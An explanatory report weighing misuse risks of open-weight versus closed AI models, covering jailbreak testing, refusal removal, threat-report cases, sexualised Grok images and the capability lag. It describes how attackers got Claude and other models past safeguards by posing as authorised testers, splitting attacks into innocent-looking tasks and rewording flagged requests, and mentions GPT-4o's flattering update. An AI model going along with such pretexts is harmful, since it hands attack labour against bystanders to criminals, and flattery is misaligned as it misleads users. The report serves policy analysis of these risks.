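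The 40-fold gains also do not apply to every kind of request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker whose team attacks models' safeguards says that companies have concentrated on a subset of dangerous requests. For some others, the team still needs only about ten minutes to get past the safeguards. A developer's system card can therefore accurately describe a model as very robust against some requests, even if users post abusive text it produced in response to others soon after release.

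The speaker also found large differences between companies. The team needed about 30 minutes to misuse the latest models from some providers and about five hours for those from others. The models that took 30 minutes matter more for bystanders' safety, provided they are capable enough for what the attacker wants to do.

Expert hours may also become a less useful measure as attackers automate the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool would need computing time and some money instead of a specialist's time. But the provider might be more likely to notice the attack if the tool had to send many requests.

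AISI timed a search that continued until it succeeded, while Bengio and colleagues give a success rate for attackers with ten attempts. AISI's hours therefore cannot be converted into such a rate. A model could do well on the ten-attempt measure and badly on AISI's if its weaknesses were rare but easy to reuse.

### When the attacker can change the model

All the results for GLM-5.2 come from tests of the model as Z.ai published it. CAISI did not test any copy with its trained refusals removed, and it describes its figures as a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse. Misuse may be much easier than that, because an attacker who cannot talk the model into helping can alter the weights instead.

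Anthropic's study shows roughly how far the true figure can lie above the lower bound. According to Vonk, Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's refusals with about $4,400 of computing and estimated that an experienced team would need about $1,200. The altered model refused only 2 to 12 percent of clearly harmful requests and did no worse on science questions. Other people had put modified versions online within days of the model's release, so a later attacker might not need to remove the refusals themselves.

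The refusals behind GLM-5.2's good performance on the 30 malicious requests may well stop someone who asks an ordinary copy and gives up when it declines. But they offer almost no protection against someone willing to change the model or look for a copy that another person has changed.

GLM-5.3 is too large for a laptop, so most attackers would have to rent data-centre hardware, and the company renting it out might ask questions. Many people will use GLM through a hosted service. CAISI did not test any hosted service, including Z.ai's, and warned that results there might differ, especially for safeguards. The published comparison is between a closed model and a self-hosted open one, so the difference may be smaller for people who use a hosted service.

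### Bans and persistence

None of these tests measured what happens to an attacker's account. A tester whose jailbreak fails can try another, but a customer who tried 30 in a row, each with an openly criminal request, would give the provider many chances to notice and might lose the account before finding one that worked. In this respect, the tests probably understate how well closed models are protected.

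In other respects, the tests overstate how much harder closed models are to misuse. CAISI used public jailbreaks, which providers can also look up and defend against. Its 30 cyber requests were single messages, so the results do not cover someone who spreads a dangerous project over many innocent-looking questions. Criminals can also keep trying for far longer than a test lasts, use a stolen access key, or buy a working jailbreak from someone more skilled.

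The published results don't show which of these errors is larger. A more realistic test would give skilled people ordinary accounts, a budget and several weeks, and record how much usable help they got before the provider stopped them. It would also have to let them switch to an open-weight model after a ban.

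## What does the record of real misuse show?

Criminals and government hackers have used closed models to attack companies, governments and private individuals, sometimes for weeks before the provider stopped them. Most of what the public knows about these attacks comes from the providers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft publish threat reports about users they have caught. Bengio and colleagues also rely on companies' analyses for their finding that state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks.

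### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. The company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the attackers got into a few of them.

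The attackers picked the targets, and Claude did most of the other work. It mapped each network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. The attackers stepped in to approve the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of what to take. In one example, Claude worked on a break-in for one to four hours, while its operator spent two to ten minutes on it.

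Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. This does not measure how much less damage the group would have done without Claude, since a well-resourced state group can hire more people. Claude also claimed to have found passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results.

The attackers got past Claude's trained refusals by claiming to work for security companies that were testing defences. Their software also divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Google reported in November 2025 that a hacker had similarly got help from its Gemini model by pretending to take part in a hacking competition.

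Anthropic caught the group because the attack went on for so long, at a pace that reached several operations per second. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Monitoring detected misuse that refusals had failed to stop, but only after several break-ins. Anthropic did not say when the campaign started, so outsiders can't judge how quickly it acted.

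The company that ran the model still had a record of the attack and could warn the victims, even if they had never dealt with it. The victims would not have had this advantage if the attackers had run a downloaded model.

### Complaints from defenders

Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers or traces of their tools. Investigators usually include these when they publish a report on a break-in. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that other organisations can look for the same signs in their own systems to find out whether the same group has attacked them.

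Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, wrote that the report gave defenders nothing to act on and that existing products could detect the techniques it described. A consultant quoted by The Stack thought Anthropic had mostly been showing off what its AI could do.

Beaumont had a point about the techniques. Anthropic itself wrote that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source testing tools, and it presented the small amount of human work as the new element. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told CyberScoop that the company had shared the missing indicators privately with technology firms. That may have helped some likely targets, but organisations that did not receive the indicators could not check their systems for them, and independent researchers could not test the attribution to China.

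Publishing the indicators would not have reduced Anthropic's control over Claude. It might have shown the attackers which of their machines Anthropic knew about, although the bans had already alerted them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) does include indicators for several cases.

### Cases from 2026

The September report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company chose the most notable and novel cases, so they are not a sample of ordinary misuse.

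| Who used Claude | Targets | What they used it for |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian-speaking espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Running phishing campaigns, and rebuilding malware whenever security software detected it |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | An airline, an energy company and several software providers, among others | Finding exposed passwords, breaking in and copying data for extortion |
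| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Searching for unknown software flaws around the clock |
| One French-speaking political hacker | 42 organisations connected with European politics, at least 14 of which the hacker breached | Breaking into websites and building a tool for looking up a movement's supporters by name |
| A French advertising agency | Readers on six continents | Writing at least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites |

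Most of the people harmed by the break-ins were bystanders. The political hacker took about 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform, including people's political opinions. The ShinyHunters affiliates got into airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records.

Trained refusals sometimes limited the harm. A Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic was producing propaganda for a radio station and asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the user attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. Claude had helped with much of the rest of the operation, including employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. Anthropic identified the operation after a tip from outside investigators.

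In several other influence operations, Anthropic stepped in before the users had built an audience. The fake news sites were already publishing when Anthropic removed the account behind them, but most of their articles had attracted little attention from real readers. Anthropic cannot follow such material outside Claude, so it relies on public reporting and outside researchers to measure the effect.

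Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models. Their stronger safeguards may explain this, but Fable 5 had been public for less than three months when the reporting period ended, and access to Mythos was limited. Hackers who were getting what they needed from older Claude models had little reason to switch, and Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

Counts of cyber misuse are hard to interpret too. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for such misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds had used Claude to make attack tools such as malware, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. OpenAI counts networks instead of accounts, and said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 since February 2024. A network can have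 one member or hundreds, so the two figures do not show which company's models attract more attackers.

### Stolen and resold access

A ban works poorly against someone using another customer's account. The political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access keys, the codes that let a customer's software send requests to a model. The hacker found the keys in software their owners had published online, then switched between them so that the requests blended in with the owners' own. One ShinyHunters attacker used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

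A stolen key gives an attacker free computing power and something to sell, and it hides the attacker's identity because the activity appears under the owner's name. The thieves took the keys from Anthropic's customers without breaking into Anthropic. Even a strict identity check at sign-up would not have helped, because the real owners would have passed it.

Brokers sell stolen keys to unauthorised resellers, who offer cheap access to closed models and replace each key when it stops working. The resellers' customers can become victims too. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised discounted access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. The group also installed a program that stole customers' Anthropic login details, and sold those details to other resellers.

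People can also get round restrictions by opening many fake accounts. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba of using more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train Alibaba's models on them. The operation peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day.

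Access controls held in one case. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, partly to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic says the attacker tried more than a dozen routes to it and failed each time, though the same person stole keys to released models.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has found that attackers use both open models and resold access to closed ones. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published in November 2026, describes a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributes the lower cost of attacks largely to hacking frameworks, programs that let a model carry out an attack step by step. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that attackers combine these frameworks with "cheap, capable open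 models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access, through a programming interface (API), to models that someone else hosts.

A person who buys resold access to Claude still faces Claude's refusals and filters, and Anthropic can cancel the key once it notices. Someone running an open model on their own machine avoids both. The NCSC did not estimate how many attackers use each route, and attackers can easily combine the two. PentAGI, one of the frameworks the NCSC named, also appears in Anthropic's account of attacks that used Claude.

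The agency added that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. For bystanders such as companies that could be attacked, fixing their own systems may therefore matter more than which models attackers can get.

### Sexual images made offline and with Grok

The people harmed by misuse of image generators are often private individuals. Someone who downloads an open image model can train it further on pictures of a particular person and produce sexual images of that person without sending a request to any company. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025), a talk given in November 2025, cites the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images. The IWF observed that offenders preferred open models for making such images because they could work offline, with little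 moderation.

Nobody knows how many images people make this way. The IWF reported finding 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. That figure covers only what its analysts found, so it leaves out material that people keep on private computers. It also doesn't show which models the offenders used.

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began replying to women's photographs by telling xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress them, and Grok posted the altered pictures publicly. xAI could see the requests and block the results, which should have made Grok easier to control. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

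The New York Times estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Times looked at a shorter period and counted only women, which may explain part of the gap between the two estimates. Neither figure counts victims, since users could make many pictures of one person and some pictures may not have shown a real person. Both are still far better estimates than anyone has for offline models, because Grok posted its output where researchers could collect it.

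On 9 January 2026, xAI limited image generation on X to paying users. Five days later, X said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. In tests published in early February, Reuters reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and each other, and often told it that the person pictured had not consented. Grok still produced sexualised images in response to 45 of the first 55 requests. ChatGPT and Gemini refused similar requests.

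All three chatbots ran on servers that their providers controlled, so the difference came from how the companies used that control. When someone gave Grok a woman's picture, xAI could have blocked the request, but that ability alone did not protect her. A hosted model with weak filters affected her much as an open one would have, and it was easier to use because users didn't need suitable hardware or technical skill.

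Regulators at least had a company to pursue. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, began investigating X on 12 January, and on 16 January California's attorney general demanded by letter that xAI stop producing the images. The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January. This pressure could lead to a change for every user at once, whereas with an offline model the police have to find each offender separately.

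Some offenders apparently used both routes. In January 2026, the Internet Watch Foundation said it had found sexualised images of girls on a dark-web forum where users claimed to have made them with Grok.

### Altered models and the search for attacks

Many open models are available with their safeguards already removed. In November 2025, Casper found about 7,000 on Hugging Face by searching for "uncensored" and "abliterated", a term for models modified to remove their refusals.

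The number is a rough measure of supply. It may include models that hardly anyone has downloaded, and it misses altered models under other names or on other sites. It also does not show how people use the models. Someone may want an uncensored model for violent fiction or legitimate security work, while a single copy of a capable model could be enough for a serious criminal.

If altered models were causing great harm, we might expect major attacks after the release of GLM-5.3, the Chinese open-weight model that alarmed Anthropic. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, discussed this question in *The cyber risk discourse is broken* on 6 October 2026.

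Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of ability that made people fear Mythos in April, yet more than a month after its weights came out, there was little public evidence that much had changed. An accidental release of Mythos would therefore probably have led to more cyberattacks, but not to a new kind of disaster. People who warned that open models would cripple computer infrastructure had made a testable prediction, which Lambert thought would probably fail.

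Later that month, a wave of newly disclosed software flaws, which some people called "Black October", led Lambert to reconsider. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" described what was coming.

Lambert also explained why a dangerous flaw does not always lead to harm. The research group Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to plant such a page and get people to open it.

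The lack of known attacks is good evidence against the most extreme warnings, but much weaker evidence against a smaller rise in ordinary attacks. If criminals had used GLM-5.3 to shut down power grids or banks, people would have noticed the damage even if nobody could identify the model. But a company that finds malware on its network usually cannot tell which model wrote it, so criminals could use GLM-5.3 often without anyone publicly connecting it to their attacks.

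Evidence of attacks also takes time to appear. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced that AI-assisted attacks had begun to rise in September. The increase therefore began before Lambert published the original argument.

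That timing fits the release of GLM-5.3's weights in August, but it doesn't show that the model caused the rise. Martin names Artex, a hacking framework, as the tool getting the most attention from the NCSC, and attackers may instead have started using better frameworks with models they already had.

### Why the counts cannot rank open and closed models

Providers can investigate misuse on their own services, but nobody routinely sees what people do with a model on a private machine. Suppose 1,000 criminals use a closed model and another 1,000 run an open one at home. The provider catches 300 of the first group, and the police catch five of the second. The published record would contain 60 times as many cases for the closed model, even though the same number of criminals used each.

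Better monitoring would make the closed model look even worse. If the provider caught 600 criminals instead of 300, its count of misuse cases would double even though its service had become safer. A provider that stopped monitoring could report almost no misuse.

The bias also affects claims about what attackers prefer. Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because dedicated teams monitor and block them there. Anthropic's cases show that some capable attackers did rely on Claude, but those cases include only attackers Anthropic caught. Attackers who chose an open model for the reason Saxe gives would not appear in Anthropic's records. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 espionage report that it could see only how people used Claude.

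Providers also decide which cases to make public. OpenAI had banned an account belonging to the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada, but the public learned of the ban only after the attack. The threat reports therefore give a minimum for misuse of closed models, and no comparable minimum exists for open ones.

A company may have commercial reasons to hide misuse cases that embarrass it, or to publicise dramatic ones that make its models look powerful and its security team look effective. Anthropic had a further reason to stress the danger of GLM-5.3, which competes with its products. Fasano and colleagues based their warning on what the model could do in tests, though they acknowledged that its abilities could also help defenders.

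Researchers could get a fairer comparison by starting with victims and offenders instead of providers' records. When police seize a computer with illegal images on it, they can check which image generator the owner had installed. Teams that respond to cyberattacks sometimes recover the attackers' tools, which may contain access keys for a hosted model or settings for a local one. If both groups routinely recorded these findings, researchers could compare how often open and closed models turn up in the same kind of case. The data would still miss careful offenders, who may be the most likely to work offline.

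## Does controlled access still protect people once open models catch up?

By the summer of 2026, an attacker refused by a closed model could download an open model about as good at hacking as the best closed models had been a few months earlier. In cybersecurity, controlled access therefore mostly delays attackers, and its value to bystanders depends on how quickly defenders repair software during the delay. For fake sexual images that delay is already over, and in biology it may be too short to help much.

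### What an open model adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what closed models and existing tools make possible. An open model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia, for example, adds very little risk. They applied their six-step method to several threats, including automated searches for software flaws.

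| Step | What the analyst asks | Their answer for software flaws in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Lone hackers, small groups or governments use a model to find flaws automatically |
| Existing risk | How much of this happens without open models? | A good deal, because attackers already have automated tools and need only one flaw |
| Existing defences | What already protects people? | Defenders run the same tools, layer their protections and pay outsiders to report flaws |
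| Evidence of marginal risk | What do open models add? | No known case of an attacker succeeding this way with an open model |
| Ease of defending against new risks | Can defences adapt? | Yes, because defenders can use models too and have better access to their own systems |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What would change the answer? | Defenders losing their lead in tools, failing to use them, or facing much more capable models |

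They concluded that open models added little to this threat. They also examined seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They noted that an incomplete study might still be right about the danger, but it could not show on its own that open models had increased it.

The fourth step depends on whether the analyst compares the open model with no AI or with the closed models already available. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker of doubtful skill who broke into at least 14 companies with help from two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker gave vague instructions and claimed to be running an authorised test. In more than 1,000 sessions the models flagged ten policy breaches, and each time the hacker reworded the request and carried on. AI seems to have added a lot to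 what this person could have done alone, but an open model would have added little more, since the closed ones were already helping.

Kapoor and colleagues wrote about models such as Llama 2, and much more capable ones have appeared since. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 made several hundred attempts to turn flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working attacks, and succeeded twice. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Claude Mythos Preview, the new model succeeded 181 times. Outside experiments, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has now reported attackers using open models.

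The comparison still has to account for the risk that exists without these models. Researchers can already find many of the same bugs without a model like Mythos, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). But finding a flaw is only the first part of an attack. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that Anthropic was most worried about Mythos Preview's ability to turn the flaws it found into complete attacks.

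The assumption most in doubt is that defenders will keep having better tools than attackers. With AI models, this can be true only while open models lag behind closed ones and defenders get to use the closed ones first.

### How far behind open models are

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the lag in cybersecurity at 4 to 7 months. Through most of 2025, it had been 6 to 10 months.

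The first of AISI's two kinds of test was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and attacks on websites. The easiest needed only a technical background, and the hardest more than ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

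The second kind of test used simulated networks. In the main test, a model with a foothold in a company's network of about 20 computers tried to complete a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for hacking. The headline figure therefore describes the best open model, and others can be further behind. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

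CAISI separately reached a similar result. It found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind closed models in cybersecurity, where it was comparable to Opus 4.6, and six months behind overall, where it was comparable to GPT-5.2.

Kimi K3 followed in July. The UK AISI / CAISI (2026) assessment found that it reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had completed it six and seven times. It was much weaker at building exploits, programs that turn a flaw into a working attack. On ExploitBench, a benchmark that uses 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target. The best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

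GLM-5.3 closed much of that gap in August. On the same benchmark, it produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be luck. Blanco reports a further test on 100 randomly chosen tasks, in which GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4 percent of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 percent. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never did. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 longer attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

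But Mythos Preview dated from April, and closed models had improved since. GLM-5.3's 50 exploits came from about one in eight of its attempts, while the best American models in the Kimi K3 assessment succeeded about half the time. This comparison is rough because the tests may have used different settings. Z.ai's own results, reported by Axios, also put GLM-5.3 behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 beat both on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws. An open model can match closed ones at finding flaws while still being months behind at exploiting them.

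### Who gets the head start

Anthropic tried to use the lag to protect people. In April 2026 it kept Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. Fasano and colleagues report that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, but a flaw stays dangerous until someone writes a repair and users install it.

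BestHub's *Claude Mythos Preview Crushes Benchmarks and Reveals 27‑Year‑Old Zero‑Day* names Apple, Google, Microsoft and Cisco among the roughly 40 participants in Glasswing. These four companies' software is so widely used that a fix by one of them can protect people who have never heard of Glasswing. A small company and its customers got no such help if no participant examined its product.

*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* points out that the US export controls of June 2026 also cut foreign security teams off from the restricted American models, and that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a day after the government imposed the controls. Both those teams and foreign criminals could download the Chinese model instead.

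Z.ai gave its vetted partners much less time with GLM-5.3, publishing the weights two weeks after announcing the model on 14 August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this delay with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic still require for their models most capable of exploiting flaws.

The testers Z.ai worked with were Chinese. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists Tsinghua and Nankai universities, a Tencent laboratory and several security companies. The testers found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects, including some in Windows, macOS and Android. None of the listed testers makes those systems, so Microsoft, Apple and Google had to rely on others to report the flaws. But Z.ai opened a disclosure site and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, so defenders without early access to the model also got some of the benefit.

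### What a few months are worth

Suppose defenders need six months to repair the flaws that a new closed model can find, and they start on the day the model reaches that ability. If an equally capable open model arrives ten months later, the repairs are already in place. If it arrives after four months, attackers have two months to exploit unrepaired flaws. The exposed period is the defenders' delay in starting plus the repair time, minus the lag between the closed and open models, or zero if the result is negative.

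| Defender | Delay in starting | Repair time | Lag | Exposed period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has access from the first day | None | 6 months | 10 months | None |
| Has access from the first day | None | 6 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| Joins the programme late | 3 months | 6 months | 4 months | 5 months |
| First gets access two weeks before the open weights come out | 3.5 months | 6 months | 4 months | 5.5 months |

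The last row shows a defender who was left out of Glasswing but joined a programme like Z.ai's. Two weeks' notice shortens that defender's exposure by only two weeks. To give such defenders the full six months, a developer would have to hold back the weights for six months.

The repair time is an assumption, and real repairs do not all finish on the same day. If defenders repaired flaws at an even rate over a year, a ten-month lag would leave a sixth of them open when the weights came out, and a four-month lag would leave two thirds.

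The example also assumes that attackers get nothing from closed models in the meantime. This makes controlled access look more protective than it is, since some of the attackers described earlier used Claude. But the example may also understate the protection, because it assumes that criminals can use a new open model on its first day, when they may need weeks or months to build tools around it. Finally, it assumes that the open model finds the same flaws as the closed one. Defenders' early repairs won't cover flaws that only the open model finds.

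Publishing a repair for a software flaw can create a new danger, because attackers can study the repair to find the flaw and then attack anyone who has not yet installed it. Blanco reports that in Anthropic's work, an exploit for one publicly listed flaw cost $20.40. At that price, an organisation that installs updates late may be less safe just after a repair comes out than it was before anyone had found the flaw. In April, Chmura (2026) predicted in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that attacks on known but unrepaired flaws would increase over the following months.

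With each more capable closed model, defenders with early access also begin another round of finding and repairing flaws. They may still be repairing the flaws they found with Mythos Preview when they start finding more with its successor.

### Do attackers have the hardware and skill?

Nathan Lambert has argued that downloading a model does not give an attacker its full capability, because running it well also takes computing hardware and software tools (summarised in 4o4-ai's *Claude Mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering*). That limits someone with only a laptop, but a criminal can pay for computing by the task. AISI estimates that one full attempt at a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices, compared with about $85 for the Claude models. An attacker who avoided hosted services for privacy might pay more.

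Skill is probably the bigger obstacle. Uren thinks trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle", but he conceded in June that attackers could not simply ask an open model to carry out a whole campaign. Open models were then mainly speeding up the work of experts. A month later, Kimi K3 completed one full attack, which weakens that point a little. However, the target network had no active defenders, and its designers had built in a path for an attacker to follow.

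Experts can now do much more in an hour. In another Anthropic test that Blanco describes, GLM-5.3 spent a day looking for unknown flaws in a popular browser, with less than an hour of an expert's attention. It found several and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. An amateur might not have known what to ask for or how to check the result, but a skilled criminal could run many such searches at once.

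Attackers may also prefer a weaker model that nobody is monitoring. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that most of the criminal economy isn't held back by any single task and could gain more from private AI help with many tasks. If so, an open model can help criminals well before it matches the best closed one, and the measured lag between open and closed models overstates how much time defenders have. Uren thinks ordinary hacking no longer requires a leading model.

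### Defenders use open models too

Closed models sometimes refuse defenders' requests, as Hugging Face found in July. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also refused a team's security requests. Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request to scan a program called OpenWorker. An open model gives such teams a tool that no provider can withhold, and the flaws that Z.ai's testers found show that this tool can be powerful.

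Attackers and defenders have different advantages even when they use the same tools. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one usable flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. But defenders can inspect their own code and systems freely. Those who can fix software quickly may well be better off when a capable open model appears. A hospital with old equipment that its manufacturer no longer updates can do little with a list of new flaws, so it may be better off if fewer people can find them.

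The best arrangement for defenders would be early access to closed models, followed by open models they can run themselves. For this to happen, closed providers would have to admit far more than 40 organisations, and open developers would have to wait longer than two weeks before releasing their models.

### Sexual images and biology

Open models have already caught up in making fake sexual images. Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that they already added considerably to this harm, because people who could tailor a model to depict a particular person could share it with others who lacked the skill. Many of these image generators could run on an iPhone or a MacBook. A safeguard on a new closed model cannot withdraw the generators people already have, but it still stops that model from making abuse as quick and public as it was on Grok.

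Kapoor and colleagues thought that preventing the spread of general image models was no longer feasible. They favoured action against versions tailored to make sexual images of real people, and against the sharing of those images. A social network that removes such an image is therefore likely to help the person pictured more than restrictions on the next image generator would.

In biology, the head start that defenders get before open models catch up might be too short to matter if, as Dario Amodei argues, an attack could be quick and a defence would take years. If the defence took five years, a ten-month head start would still leave people exposed for 50 months, and a four-month head start for 56, so giving selected defenders early access would hardly help. To protect people until the defence was ready, controlled access would have to last for years, and every developer of a sufficiently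 capable model would have to maintain it or find a way to publish weights without the dangerous ability.

This argument matters only if models make biological attacks substantially easier. Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in getting the information they would need. They add that information may not be the main barrier to an attack. But those studies tested much weaker models, and a model that can help solve practical problems may add more than one that only supplies facts. The lag of 4 to 7 months that AISI found doesn't answer this question either, because AISI measured only cybersecurity.

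### Copied answers and stolen weights

A developer can shorten the lag by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. This can save much of the work of learning to produce good answers. Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of distilling Claude. Identity checks and bans make distillation harder, so they also help preserve the head start that closed models give defenders.

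Refusals may also help, because a model that never writes exploits provides no examples of them to anyone training a copy on its outputs. Its answers to ordinary programming questions may still teach the copy useful skills.

Nobody knows how much of the progress in open models comes from distillation. Lawfare quotes Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, as doubting that it can account for Kimi K3's performance. His doubt is more credible because OpenAI sells closed models and would have an interest in blaming copying. Besides any distillation, Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 by having it practise security tasks in controlled environments. Abdullahi notes in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai improved the model through further training without replacing the underlying model. It did so within two months of releasing GLM-5.2.

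Better protection against copying would therefore probably slow open models' progress without stopping it. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that publish the weights of capable models. Attackers need only one of these developers to catch up, so the lag depends on whichever publishes a comparable model first.

If someone stole a closed model's weights, the lag would end at once. In the example above, a theft on the day defenders got access would leave them exposed for the whole six months.

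A thief could also take an internal-only model. Outsiders cannot distil such a model because they cannot send it questions, but its weights still sit on the company's servers. If someone stole them a month before any defender had access, the exposed period would be seven months. Defenders might not know that an attacker had started first, since a thief who wanted to use the model would have good reason to keep the theft quiet.

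## Are the users of closed models safer themselves?

The provider of a closed model can fix it, step in when someone is in danger, and remove customers who cheat others. In return, users hand over their conversations and accept that the provider can change or withdraw the model. They are safer only if the provider uses this power well, and plaintiffs in dozens of lawsuits against OpenAI argue that OpenAI has not.

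### Updates that reach everyone

The ChatGPT update of April 2025 shows how central control can both spread a fault and remove it. Users got the flattering version of GPT-4o without choosing it, and many probably did not know about the change. OpenAI then restored the previous version, which removed the fault for everyone without users having to do anything.

If OpenAI had published the new version as a download, fewer people would probably have encountered the fault at first, because cautious users could have waited to install it. But those who had installed it would have had to notice the problem and restore the old version themselves, and people who have come to trust a flattering chatbot may be the least likely to do that.

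A quick repair also depends on the company wanting to make one. Flattery may keep people using a product, so a provider has less reason to remove mild flattery than flattery that causes a public outcry. Eight state attorneys general made a related accusation when they sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states treat some models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was manipulating users and making them dependent.

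Providers can also make changes that users cannot see. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the model's help with developing advanced AI systems. Fortune (2026) reports that the model still answered such requests, but less effectively, and that users got no notice. By contrast, when Fable 5's restrictions on biology and cybersecurity apply, users see a message that a weaker model is answering.

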